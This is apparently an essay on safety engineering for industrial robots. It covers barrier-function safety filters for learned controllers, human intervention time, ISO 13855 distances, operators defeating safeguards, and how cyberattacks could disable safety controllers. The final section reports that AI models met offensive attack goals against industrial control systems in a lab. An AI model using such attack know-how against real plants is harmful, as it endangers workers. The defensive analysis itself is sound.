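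A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. The designer chooses a function h of the robot's state that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it isn't. As Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues explain in *VLPSA* (2026), the robot stays within the safe set if its commands always satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant in the simplest version. The robot may approach the boundary, but it has to do so more slowly as h shrinks. Many times a second, a program called a safety filter finds the command closest to the original one that satisfies the condition. If the original already satisfies it, the filter changes nothing.

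*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) compares a filter that switches between controllers with a smoother one, using a robot arm handling a bag that could spill. Without a filter, the arm always lifted the bag and spilled it. With the switching filter, the arm lifted the bag the least but also moved very little along the table. A smoother filter can leave the robot more useful, though switching is easier to verify.

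### A robot approaching a wall

A mobile robot driving straight at a wall at speed v needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, where b is the rate at which its brakes can slow it. At 1.5 metres per second and a braking rate of 1 metre per second squared, that distance is 1.125 metres.

A Simplex monitor compares the robot's stopping distance under full braking with its distance to the wall, d. It does nothing while d is larger. When the two are equal, it switches to the backup, which is full braking, and the robot stops at the wall. In practice, a designer would measure d to a line some way in front of the wall.

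A barrier function for the same robot is the distance that would be left after braking:

h = d − v²/(2b)

If u is the robot's acceleration towards the wall, then h changes at the rate −v − vu/b. Putting this into the barrier condition and solving for u gives the largest acceleration the filter allows:

u ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

The table uses α = 1 per second and assumes that the robot is still moving at 1.5 metres per second at each distance.

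| Distance to the wall (m) | h (m) | What the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 2.875 | Accelerating at up to 0.92 m/s² |
| 2.625 | 1.5 | Holding the current speed |
| 1.875 | 0.75 | Braking at 0.5 m/s² or harder |
| 1.125 | 0 | Full braking at 1 m/s² |

If the learned controller keeps commanding a steady speed, the filter starts braking gently at 2.625 metres. The Simplex monitor would brake fully, but only after another metre and a half. A larger α makes the filter brake later and more sharply.

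### What the guarantee depends on

The calculation guarantees that the robot will stop before the wall only if its inputs are correct. Suppose oil on the floor halves the robot's deceleration to 0.5 metres per second squared. If the Simplex monitor still switches at 1.125 metres from the wall, the robot hits it at about 1.06 metres per second, more than two-thirds of its original speed.

The sensing also has to be correct. If the scanner overestimates the distance to the wall by 30 centimetres, the robot brakes late and hits the wall at about 0.77 metres per second. A delay of 0.2 seconds between measurement and braking has the same effect, because the robot covers 30 centimetres in that time. An attacker who falsifies the sensor data could cause a much larger error.

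The third condition is that the backup can still bring the robot to a safe state. If the obstacle is a forklift approaching at 1 metre per second, it covers another 1.5 metres while the robot brakes, so the robot would have to start braking when the forklift is 2.625 metres away. Even then, the forklift could drive into the stationary robot. If a person steps out half a metre ahead, the robot is immediately outside the safe set and no command can bring it back in time. Hard braking is not a safe backup for a humanoid robot, because the robot may fall forwards.

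The guarantee for the filter in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) assumes that the hazard is stationary, the robot and its surroundings are known exactly, the starting state is safe, and a safe command always exists. Several of these assumptions fail in real use, so Agarwal treats the reduction in collisions as a test result rather than a proof. If the filter finds no safe command, it sends the robot the original command. A Simplex design would switch to its backup then, and a factory robot should at least stop.

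### Tests with learned controllers

A vision-language-action model controls a robot by following instructions in words, such as "put the banana in the bowl". Because the model learns from demonstrations, the robot can complete a task while its forearm sweeps a glass off the table. Training the model on dangerous situations helps only in situations that resemble the examples. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that checking the wording of an instruction doesn't establish whether the resulting movement is physically safe. A filter checks the movement itself, and its designer doesn't need to understand or retrain the model.

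Agarwal tested a filter on a physical SO-101, a small tabletop arm. The filter surrounds the gripper, wrist and forearm with five virtual ellipsoids and keeps them away from another ellipsoid around the hazard, which it tracks by camera. The arm attempted four placement tasks four times each, with and without the filter, while a bottle or box obstructed its path.

| | Without filter | With filter |
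|---|---|---|
| Arm touched the hazard | 11 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| Arm completed the task | 13 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

The filter helped considerably, but the arm still touched the hazard in nearly one in five attempts. Sixteen attempts are too few to estimate either rate precisely. In a much larger simulation with moving hazards, the collision rate fell from 66% to 27%.

The filter of Wilkinson and colleagues protects the whole arm and whatever it is holding. In simulation, the filter raised the share of attempts without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%, but only to 76.7% when it ignored the held object. They also ran it on a Franka FR3, a full-sized research arm, with a model trained on 430 demonstrations of putting a banana in a bowl on an uncluttered table. In clutter, the arm hit several objects without the filter and none with it. The arm also completed the task twice while a person and a ball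 repeatedly got in its way. These tests show that the filter can run fast enough on real hardware, but not how often it works, because no success rates were reported for them.

A filter can protect the surroundings and still make the task fail, because its corrections push the arm into positions that the demonstrations never covered. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Intervention-Robust VLA* by varying the demonstrations. People guided a Franka Panda arm to the goal along curved paths and paths offset to the left or right, without increasing the total number of demonstrations. With obstacles in the way, the share of attempts that succeeded without a collision rose from 0% for the original models to 90% in the best setting, which suggests that training can recover much of the lost performance.

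None of these filters could replace a safety controller. Agarwal's filter runs on the same laptop as the learned model, so one crash could stop both. It also relies on other learned models to name and find the hazard. In 6 of 624 simulated attempts, a wrong name led it to guard the wrong object. The perception that supplies its numbers is too complex to verify, even though the barrier calculation is simple enough. A factory could reasonably use such a filter to make protective stops rarer, with a scanner and a separate safety controller as backup.

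### A safe movement in the wrong task

The main objection to these monitors is that they detect unsafe motion but not a wrong task. An arm can pour the wrong chemical into a tank, or pack a cracked brake disc, while its speed and distance from people satisfy every barrier function in this section.

Wilkinson and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem. In some simulated tasks, the model directed the arm toward an object that the filter was protecting, and the arm repeatedly failed to reach it. On one set of tasks, the success rate fell from 49.5% to 39.0%, although the share of attempts that were both successful and free of collisions almost doubled.

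Some researchers are trying to make the filters account for what objects are, not just where they are. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) cites work by Brunke and colleagues that uses barrier functions to enforce these semantic constraints, which might include keeping a cup of water away from a laptop. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tests filters that take their rules in words. A single filter working from camera images did somewhat better than the unfiltered robot, but collisions still occurred in 46% of the scenes in one task and 72% in another. Filters like these lose the main advantage of a simple monitor because a learned model has to interpret the rule.

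For most factory work, ordinary controls on the task are more dependable. The production system can restrict the robot to approved jobs, a barcode reader can block the wrong drum, and a worker can check the order before the robot starts.

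## Whether a person can intervene in time

Even a dependable stop function with a well-chosen safe state does nothing until something triggers it. To trigger it in time, a person has to notice the problem, understand that it is dangerous, decide to act, reach the control and be willing to use it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes four similar conditions for people who oversee any AI system. The person needs causal power (an action open to them would avert the risk), epistemic access (they know the risk is imminent and which action to take), self-control (they can carry the action out) and fitting intentions (they want to avert the risk). A person near a moving robot can quickly lose causal power, because pressing a button can prevent a collision only while the robot is further away than the distance it will cover before it stops.

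### The time budget

A mobile robot is travelling at 1.5 metres per second towards a worker who has their back to it. A supervisor within reach of a stop button takes 2 seconds to notice and press it, and the robot then takes 0.3 seconds to stop. All these values are illustrative, as is the table's breakdown of the 2 seconds.

| Step | Time (s) | Distance the robot covers (m) |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor notices the robot | 0.8 | 1.20 |
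| Understands that it will hit someone | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Decides to stop it | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Reaches the button and presses it | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| The robot brakes | 0.3 | 0.23 |
| Total | 2.3 | 3.23 |

A laser scanner that responds in 0.1 seconds would cut the total stopping distance to under 40 centimetres, because the robot would travel only 15 centimetres before it began to brake.

If braking starts after a delay t, the stopping distance from the wall example becomes vt + v²/(2b), where v is the robot's speed and the braking rate b is now 5 metres per second squared. Better brakes would hardly help the supervisor, because halving the braking time shortens the stopping distance by only 11 centimetres, compared with 60 for halving the time the supervisor takes to notice the problem. If the button is 3 metres away, walking to it takes almost 2 more seconds, in which the robot travels nearly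 3 more metres.

The same formula gives the highest speed at which a person could be the main protection. If the worker is 1 metre from the robot, a supervisor who needs 2 seconds can prevent a collision only at speeds below about 0.5 metres per second. With the scanner, the robot could travel at up to 2.7 metres per second.

Two seconds is also optimistic, because it assumes the supervisor is already looking roughly toward the robot. A supervisor looking elsewhere may not notice the robot at all.

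### The separation distance in ISO 13855

Machine designers do a similar calculation when they decide where to put a safeguard. The standard for this is ISO 13855, whose third edition appeared in November 2024. It covers light curtains, scanners, pressure-sensitive mats, interlocked gates and some hand and foot controls. The separation distance is the minimum distance from the hazard zone to the point where a safeguard responds to a person. It has to be long enough for the dangerous movement to end before the person reaches the zone.

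Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the formula:

S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

- S is the separation distance in millimetres, and it may never be less than 100.
- K is the speed at which a person approaches: 2,000 millimetres per second for a reaching arm, or 1,600 for someone walking.
- T is the overall response time. It adds together the response time of the safety devices, the time the machine takes to stop and a tolerance. A designer who measures it has to use the highest of ten measurements.
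- D_DS is how far a person can reach through or past the safeguard before it responds. If several kinds of reach are possible, the largest counts.
- Z is an extra distance for the particular application, for example to allow for measurement error or brakes that weaken with use.

In a palletising cell that workers can enter through a light curtain, suppose the robot arm stops half a second after someone breaks a beam. K × T is then 800 millimetres at walking speed. If the beams are far enough apart for a person's arm to reach 850 millimetres through them undetected, and Z is 100 millimetres, the curtain has to be at least 1.75 metres from the hazard zone.

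For reaching arms, if a speed of 2,000 millimetres per second gives a required distance above 500 millimetres, the designer may recalculate with 1,600 millimetres per second, but the distance must still be at least 500 millimetres. With a response time of 0.3 seconds and no supplements, the higher speed gives 600 millimetres and the lower gives 480, so the required distance is 500.

The 2024 edition also covers hazards that move. If nobody knows which direction the person will come from, the designer adds a term S_M for the distance the hazard itself travels:

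S_M = v₀T − (d/2)t_m² + (a/2)t_s²

v₀ is the robot's speed when the safeguard responds, d is its braking rate, t_m is the braking time, a is the rate at which it may still be accelerating, and t_s is the response time of the safety control system. For the robot in the aisle, T is 0.4 seconds. If the robot isn't accelerating, S_M is 600 − 225 = 375 millimetres, which matches the scanner's total in the time budget. But the worker may be walking towards the robot, which adds 640 millimetres, so the scanner has to detect them at just over a metre, before any supplements are added.

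Neither formula has a term for a supervisor. T begins when the sensor responds, and the only human quantities are how fast people approach and how far they reach. Replacing the light curtain at the palletising cell with a supervisor who has a button would raise T from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds and, with the same supplements, the required distance from 1.75 to almost 5 metres.

ISO 13855 doesn't cover people who run, jump or fall, or anyone under 14. Someone running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.5 metres while the palletising arm stopped, instead of the 0.8 metres in the calculation.

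### What watching does to the watcher

The time budget was for a supervisor who was paying attention. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation makes such attention hard to sustain. Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants such as chemical works. Designers who regard operators as unreliable try to remove them, but leave them the tasks that nobody knows how to automate, which usually include watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

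Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. Automatic alarms therefore have to monitor the system, but someone must still notice if an alarm breaks. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Someone who hasn't been controlling a process also knows less about its current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor called by an alarm doesn't have that time and must act on minimal information. The control system may also have hidden the problem by compensating for it. For example, a robot controller might send more and more current to a worn joint, so the arm keeps its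 position until the joint gives way. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

Her advice on emergencies depends on how fast the failure develops:

- If the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a manual shutdown is usable.
- For somewhat faster failures, a thoroughly practised response may buy time, but it takes frequent training on a realistic simulator.
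- For failures within a few seconds, only a reliable automatic response will do. If that is impossible and the cost of failure is unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

A robot arm swinging towards a person belongs in the last group. A wrong order usually belongs in the first.

*Ironies of Automation* is an argument rather than an experiment, and its half-hour limit comes from vigilance research published in 1950. Later experiments support much of the argument. Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task that was partly or wholly automated by an expert system (software that applies experts' rules). They measured situation awareness, roughly a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. Low awareness was associated with slower decisions when the expert system failed. How much awareness people lost depended on their level of control over the task. Endsley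 and Kiris thought people most likely lost awareness because they shifted from processing information actively to processing it passively.

A meta-analysis published in 2014 combined 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. It ranked the conditions within each experiment and used Kendall's tau to measure how consistently the rankings agreed. Tau runs from −1 (always opposite) to +1 (always the same). More automation went with better performance while everything worked (+0.51). It also went with worse performance when the automation broke down and people had to do the task themselves (−0.34), and with lower situation awareness (−0.29).

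The pattern was much stronger in six experiments that compared a system that chose the action with one that only supplied or analysed information. The figure for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, although only two of the six appear to have measured it. The two workers in the bin-picking example differ in the same way. If the result carries over, the worker who only confirms the software's choice will be less ready when the software goes wrong than the one who taps a casting.

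Rankings show the direction and consistency of an effect but not its size, so an employer can't use them to work out how many tenths of a second a supervisor will lose.

### From simulators to the factory floor

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. They worked on simulated tasks, and none had supervised the same machine for three years without an incident. The most relevant experiment is probably the one by Li, Wickens and colleagues, in which people controlled a simulated robotic arm in routine and abnormal situations. It showed the largest benefit for routine work, the largest drop in workload and the greatest loss of awareness of all the experiments in the meta-analysis.

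Losing manual skill matters less in a factory than in a cockpit. A pilot whose autopilot fails has to fly the aircraft, so faded skills can be fatal, but a factory supervisor usually only has to press a button to stop the robot. People still need practice for emergencies where stopping is not safe, such as when they have to release the right brake to free a colleague's trapped arm or guide a humanoid into a crouch by remote control.

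Problems with noticing are more likely to carry over to robot cells, because they come from watching something that rarely goes wrong, whether a good autopilot or a good robot cell. Laboratory results may even overstate how well people notice problems, because participants know they are being tested. But many factory supervisors move about and do other work, so they may stay more alert than a person in front of a screen.

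Research on driving doesn't settle whether a person can intervene in time. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed findings. In some studies, drivers glanced away from the road much more often when the automated system was on. Some studies found that the system led to an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

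More fundamentally, Jamieson and Skraaning don't expect experimental data to predict how people will perform a task in a complex workplace, because they consider simple and complex systems different in kind. They would rather develop design principles by observing complex workplaces. This is a good reason not to copy a reaction time from a simulator into a factory's risk assessment, but a weaker reason to ignore the experiments, since an employer who assumes that supervisors stay fully alert is also making a prediction, and with less evidence.

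Little direct evidence exists on people who supervise several factory robots. Two experiments in the meta-analysis used simulated unmanned aircraft, and in one of them each person supervised several aircraft. Neither experiment found that awareness fell as automation increased. They don't show how quickly someone supervising forty robots would respond when one is about to hit a person.

### Why workers defeat safeguards

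People are often too slow to intervene, so automatic safeguards have to provide most of the protection. But workers sometimes disable these safeguards by taping down a gate switch, removing a panel or bridging a contact. They then have only their own attention and a stop button to protect them.

*Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) examined how common this was in German metalworking. The study drew on 940 questionnaires from inspectors and other safety specialists, and inspectors also examined 202 actual cases in detail. The specialists estimated that 14% of protective devices were permanently defeated and another 23% temporarily. Modern machines were affected as well as old ones.

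Workers most often needed to defeat a safeguard to clear a fault or set up the machine, frequently because they couldn't see the process properly with the guard closed. On some machines, certain operations were impossible without tampering. Tampering also made work faster, and often nobody objected. Operators rated the resulting danger much lower than inspectors did.

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024) reports a newer survey of 839 people, most of them safety professionals, from 2020 to 2022. They estimated that 27.2% of machines had a defeated safeguard, 10% permanently. This figure is not directly comparable with the 37% of 2006, because the newer survey counted machines instead of devices and covered many industries. In wood and metal processing, the closest match to the earlier study, the estimate was 39.6%. Even so, 57% of respondents believed the practice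 had declined over the previous decade.

Fault clearing was again the most common occasion, named by 63%. It is also dangerous around robots, since many of the people whose deaths Layne counted in the US were clearing jams or looking for faults. A worker who reaches past a defeated gate switch to free a stuck box may be half a metre from the arm, too close for a colleague to react in time.

Just over half of the respondents said a superior had known about a defeated safeguard, and only 17% could say definitely that this had never happened. Where managers tolerated the practice, 33% of machines were affected, compared with 23% elsewhere. Respondents from tolerant companies were also about twice as likely to report an accident caused by a defeated safeguard (37% against 18%). These figures don't prove that tolerance causes accidents, because companies that tolerate tampering may also be careless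 in other ways. DGUV also recruited respondents through trade fairs, seminars and social media, so people interested in the problem may be overrepresented.

EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item about the survey, attributes about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany to defeated safeguards. None of the survey's 16 questions asked for a number of injuries, so this figure must come from a further estimate.

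Discipline alone is unlikely to stop tampering, because the problem comes partly from the design. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) traces much of the tampering to machines that offer no safe way to set them up or find a fault. A robot cell could have a camera aimed at the gripper, a window where jams occur, or a slow mode with an enabling switch that lets the worker watch the fault happen. The type of safeguard also matters. In the DGUV survey, 45% of respondents said workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards such as gates, but only 15% said so of protective devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less. However, a light curtain can't stop a flying part, and its separation distance takes up floor space.

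### Responsibility without control

An employer can easily write "the operator monitors the robot and stops it if necessary" into a procedure. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green examined 41 policies of this kind for software that helps governments make decisions. Green found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies nevertheless create a false sense of security. Agencies can therefore adopt faulty software, and the people operating it can be blamed for its errors. Training can correct this only to a limited extent.

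Green would instead require the institution to show that the software is suitable and that any human oversight works, and to present this evidence for public review before using the software.

Green wrote about government, but the criticism also applies to robots. In the 2018 Uber crash, the system made the test driver's role almost impossible to perform at the critical moment, yet the driver still bore the liability. Workers can also be blamed when a safeguard has been defeated. If a worker is hurt after taping down a gate switch, the tape is easy to find, but it is harder to show that the machine had no other way to clear the fault and that the shift manager had known for months.

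Human overrides are still worth having for hazards that no designer foresaw. The problem arises when an employer counts the person as a reduction in risk and so leaves out a scanner or runs the robot faster. Machinery standards already treat the emergency stop as a backup to safeguards, and Green's argument supports treating the supervisor the same way. The employer should provide a supervisor where one helps, but the risk assessment should not count the supervisor as reducing risk without evidence that they can act in time.

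Four measures could make a supervisor more effective. They address part of Green's criticism, because each changes the employer's arrangements and not only the worker's instructions.

**Fewer and better alarms.** Suppose an alarm sounds ten times a shift for harmless reasons and a real danger arises once in 50 shifts. The supervisor hears 500 false alarms for each real one, and will probably learn to silence the alarm without looking. Bainbridge warned that too many flashing red lights confuse the operator, and recommended analyzing the alarms to direct people to the right part of the plant. She also reported a suggestion to wire the main displays directly to the process, so that they don't depend on the computer the operator must check. This would also help if an attacker falsified what the computer displays.

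**Limits on robots per supervisor.** If each robot calls for help once every 20 minutes on average and each call takes a minute, ten robots keep the supervisor busy half the time. In a simple queueing model with random calls, the average wait before the supervisor responds is s × ρ/(1 − ρ), where s is the average length of a call and ρ is the share of time the supervisor is busy. The average wait is 1 minute with ten robots (ρ = 0.5) and 9 minutes with 18 (ρ = 0.9). Real waits would be somewhat shorter, because a robot that is already waiting makes no new calls. The limit on robots per supervisor should therefore depend on how long a robot can safely wait, and a robot that can't wait at all needs an automatic stop.

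**Authority to stop without penalty.** If an injury is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, pressing the button is right whenever the chance of an injury exceeds about 0.1%. If fear of a reprimand makes a needless stop seem 100 times as bad to a worker, they would, by the same reasoning, wait until the chance is about 9%, and by then it may be too late. A written right to stop the robot changes little if the worker's bonus depends on output. Managers would have to accept needless stops in practice, for example by leaving them out of individual performance figures. They could still investigate frequent stops, which may well be caused by a fault in the robot cell.

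*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that people overseeing a system need good information and controls, but also work designed to keep them engaged. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were there. She suggested letting operators control the process manually for a short period each shift, which would also preserve their skills. In a robot cell, the supervisor could set up jobs and clear routine faults in a safe mode, which is more interesting than watching and keeps them familiar with how the robot normally moves.

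The best-run plants may need drills most, because their supervisors hardly ever see a real emergency and get no other practice. A drill shouldn't make the robot misbehave. Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system if someone artificially raises its failure rate. Inserting deliberate mistakes into the plans that workers approve carries the same risk. Pushing a dummy into the path of a slow robot in an otherwise empty aisle would test the same response.

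The employer should time each drill from the moment the dummy appears until the robot stops, and plan for the slowest result instead of the average, as ISO 13855 does with machines. After ten drills, even if the next emergency is just like them, there is a 1 in 11 chance that the supervisor will take longer than in any of them. Supervisors will probably be slower in real emergencies, because people soon come to expect drills. If the slowest drill takes 3 seconds and a person stepping into the aisle leaves only 1 second to stop the robot, more training is unlikely to cut the time enough. The employer then has to slow the robot, keep people out of the aisle or install a scanner.

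## How a cyberattack could defeat safety functions

A scanner can stop a robot much sooner than a supervisor can, but only if the safety controller is running the program the integrator installed. If an attacker changes that program to ignore the scanner, the robot can drive into someone even though its scanner, wiring and brakes work. Performance levels don't reflect this risk, because they measure how often parts fail by chance.

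### Faults and attacks

Many stop functions have two channels because a random fault is unlikely to hit both at once. But both channels usually lead to the same safety controller. An attacker who can modify its program can disable both with a single change, so the second channel adds no protection against this attack. Attackers also look for weaknesses that designers overlooked when planning for known causes of failure in both channels, such as heat.

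Identical robots share the same weaknesses, so one attack can defeat the stop function on all of them. A company might have forty mobile robots, each with a 0.1% chance per year of a dangerous failure in its stop function. If the failures are independent, the company should expect 0.04 failures a year, and two or more robots would fail in the same year only about once in 1,300 years. An attack that works on all forty robots and has a 0.1% chance of happening each year would cause the same average number of failures, but all forty robots would fail together. The 0.1% chance of an attack is also a guess, because nobody can measure the rate of attacks on a test bench.

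An attack may spread between robots. Recorded Future (2026), a threat intelligence company, describes a wireless flaw that could let an attacker within radio range take full control of one robot and then of others nearby.

Attackers can also wait until people are near the robot, such as during the day shift, whereas a random fault may develop when nobody is there. The robot's own sensors might help them choose the time. Recorded Future cites researchers who found that the Unitree G1, a humanoid, sent data to outside servers every five minutes without its operator's knowledge, possibly including video and maps of its surroundings.

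Self-tests may not reveal an attack, because they check for faults such as a stuck contact or damaged memory, and an altered program can run perfectly on sound hardware. Unlike replacing a faulty relay, restoring the original program doesn't solve the problem if the attacker can still get in.

### What lies between the button and the motors

Whether an emergency stop survives a cyberattack depends on how its button is connected to the motors. *Security Landscape for Robotics* (Shah, 2019) distinguishes software emergency stops from hard-wired ones. In many robots, though, the wire from the button leads to a programmable safety controller, so the stop still depends on software. A stop is fully hard-wired only if the button cuts the motors' power through fixed circuits, such as relays, with no program in between.

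| Path from the stop control to the motors | Attacker controls the robot controller | Attacker can also change the safety controller's program |
|---|---|---|
| App, planning software, robot controller | May fail | May fail |
| Button, programmable safety controller, drives | Works | May fail |
| Button, relays, motor power | Works | Works |

The middle row assumes that the two controllers are really separate. If the robot controller can rewrite the safety controller's settings, an attacker who takes over the robot controller may soon control the safety controller too.

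The disadvantage of the relay in the last row is that it can't level a ladle of molten metal or make a humanoid crouch before it cuts the power. A relay with a fixed delay would give the safety controller time to do these things, but a humanoid would still fall if an altered program didn't make it crouch.

### Four kinds of loss

An attacker who has compromised only the robot controller can still give it harmful commands that break no safety limit. An arm could put a heavy box where it will topple, or pour metal into a cracked mould, while staying below its speed cap and inside its permitted area, so the safety controller would not intervene. A hard-wired emergency stop would work, but someone would first have to notice that a normal-looking movement was wrong.

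A cyberattack may also cause harm outside the factory, where a robot's emergency stop cannot protect people. *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, argues that after an intrusion a manufacturer could have working machines and a warehouse full of parts that nobody will accept, because nobody trusts the production records. If a robot had welded car parts badly for a week, people could be hurt on the road months later.

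Limits protect people only if an attacker can't change a command after the limits have been applied. Shah describes work by Alemzadeh and colleagues on surgical robots. The software checked each command for safety, but an attack could alter the command before the robot carried it out, which could make the arm jerk abruptly. The remedy is to make the last check as close to the motors as possible and to protect commands from changes on the way.

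Altering the safety settings or logic is more dangerous, because people keep relying on a safeguard that no longer works, such as a scanner they walk past every day. Changing a limit can be as harmful as disabling a sensor. If an attacker raised the manual-mode speed limit from 250 millimetres per second to 2 metres per second, the arm could move half a metre before a person began to react, instead of six centimetres. A stop button wired through relays would still work, but the technician would have much less time to press it, and a button read by the altered program might do nothing.

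If an attacker falsifies the sensor data or the operator's display, a hard-wired stop still works, but people may have no reason to press it. A worker beside the robot can see where the arm is, but a supervisor in a control room has to rely on the screen. False sensor data can also keep the safety controller from triggering a protective stop. If a scanner signal always indicated an empty aisle, the robot would not stop when someone entered, and only a person who could see the aisle would know.

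The attacker may also block the stop, most easily when it is only a message to software. Bonaci and colleagues, whose work Shah summarises, describe attacks on remotely operated surgical robots in which the robot ignores the surgeon and does something else. If the surgeon could stop such a robot only by sending a command over the same link, they would have no override, whereas a hard-wired button beside the patient would still work.

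Triggering the stop too often can be almost as effective an attack as blocking it. Shah suggests that a rival company could attack a software emergency stop to interrupt production. Ten false stops a shift, at three minutes each, would halt production for half an hour, or about 6% of an eight-hour shift. Workers already defeat safeguards that slow them down, so some would probably bypass the sensor that seemed to be causing the stops. The emergency stop would still work if someone pressed it, but the workers would have lost the faster automatic protection. With a humanoid, a false stop that cuts the power could cause an injury, and a hard-wired emergency stop would not help, because it also cuts the power.

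### Triton and Stuxnet

In 2017, malware later named Triton got into the safety controllers that were supposed to shut down a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia if the process became dangerous. Each controller had three processors that compared their results, so that a fault in one could not disable the protection. The attackers' code caused a mismatch between the processors, and part of the plant shut down. Investigators then found the malware.

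The attackers probably didn't intend this shutdown. The redundant processors exposed a mistake in the attackers' code, but if the code had been free of mistakes, all three processors would have run the same altered program and agreed with one another. The controllers also had a physical key that could block program changes, but someone had left it in the position that allowed them.

Triton did not involve robots, and the safety controller in a robot cell is usually smaller and does a simpler job than the one Triton attacked, but the same weakness applies. If engineers can load a new safety program over a network, an attacker with enough access to that network may be able to load one too.

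Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, is the best-known case of falsified readings. It damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges in Iran by changing how they ran while the operators' displays showed normal values. A working stop button would have been little use to an operator who believed those values. Operators can't see inside a centrifuge, but anyone near a robot arm can see it move, so the comparison is closest for a supervisor who watches many robots from another room.

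### Demonstrations on robots

The most direct evidence about robots comes from an industrial transport robot described in *An Introduction to Robot System Cybersecurity* (Zhu, Rass and colleagues, 2021). Its laser scanners were connected to a safety controller that cut the motors' power when an object came too close. Researchers found that an attacker could replace the controller's program. The robot would then still detect obstacles but not stop for them, and the attacker could also disable its emergency stop.

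The problem had ordinary causes: the default passwords were unchanged, and nothing separated the robot's wireless network from its safety controller. The manufacturer acknowledged it and has since fixed it.

A robot like this can carry up to 250 kilograms. At 1.5 metres per second, that load alone has about 280 joules of energy, the same as a 29-kilogram weight that has fallen one metre. The scanners were safety-rated, and the attack didn't require any of them to fail. A more reliable scanner or a second identical one would not have helped, because the altered program would have ignored it too.

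The finding also shows that labeling a button "emergency" does little to ensure that it will work. To someone in the robot's path, the scanners and the button would have looked like two safeguards, but both depended on one program. A separate relay circuit for the button would have kept the emergency stop working, although a person with their back to the robot would have had no reason to press it.

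In 2017, Quarta and colleagues from Politecnico di Milano and the security company Trend Micro experimentally analyzed an industrial robot controller and reported a different weakness. According to Shah, they altered the controller's calibration values, which correct for known errors in each joint's measured position. The motor then moved erratically because the controller was correcting for an error that didn't match the real one.

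Even a small, steady error in these values could matter near people. If a joint's angle is wrong by 5 degrees, the tip of an arm 1.5 metres long is about 13 centimetres from its calculated position. A virtual boundary that keeps the arm away from a worker would be off by a similar distance. A safety controller with its own sensors and protected calibration could detect the error, but one that used the same values would have the same error. Shah recommends that robots check their calibration and confirm that their components are authentic when they start up.

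A hard-wired emergency stop should still cut motor power to the erratic arm, since it doesn't rely on data about the arm's position. A category 1 stop is less certain, because the drives could behave unpredictably during braking.

Both demonstrations showed that an attack was possible on a particular machine, but neither measured how many factories have the same weakness. They took place some years ago, so manufacturers have had time to learn from them. The flaw in the next case became public in 2026.

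### A flaw in collaborative robots

CVE-2026-8153 is a flaw in PolyScope 5, the software that runs Universal Robots' collaborative arms. TechRadar's *'Security of your network is essential to security of your robot'* reports a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The software didn't properly check commands it received over the network, so an attacker who could reach the affected service could take complete control of the robot controller without logging in.

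Vera Mens, a researcher at the security company Claroty, found the flaw and reported it through the US cybersecurity agency CISA and another coordination centre. Universal Robots fixed it in version 5.25.1. At the time of disclosure, CISA had received no reports that anyone had exploited it.

The score reflects how badly an attacker could compromise the computer, not how likely the robot is to injure someone. An attacker who takes complete control of the robot controller doesn't necessarily control the safety controller. If the two are independent, the attacker can move the arm but can't exceed the limits on speed and force, and the emergency stop still works. These protections are less reassuring for a collaborative arm than for a fenced one, because people stand next to a collaborative arm and a sharp tool can injure them even at low force.

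An attacker also needs to reach the robot over a network, and the affected service has to be switched on. Universal Robots says its products are not meant to be directly accessible from the internet. DeMarinis and colleagues, whose work Shah describes, searched the internet for computers running the Robot Operating System, a software platform popular in research. A single scan found only 15, 11 of them in cloud providers' networks. But TechRadar points out that a compromised workstation inside the factory could reach a robot if nothing separates them on the network.

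A security fix protects a robot only if someone installs it. Zhu and colleagues note that industrial robots don't commonly get regular updates, because factories want them to run without interruption. An employer may therefore leave a known flaw unfixed for months to avoid losing a few hours of production.

### What AI changes

Attackers have usually had to study an industrial network for a long time before they could do physical damage. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, recommends that defenders use this time to hunt for them. AI could greatly shorten that time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that the US national laboratory PNNL estimated that AI cut the time needed to reconstruct an attack from several weeks to three hours. That test used a model from 2025, so it probably understates what current models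 can do.

On 6 October 2026, the US consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton published tests of advanced AI models on industrial equipment. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the models met all eight attack objectives in an isolated laboratory in Virginia. The laboratory represented a factory and had hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robot arm. In one run, a model went from the edge of the network to taking actions in the industrial control zone in just over 16 minutes.

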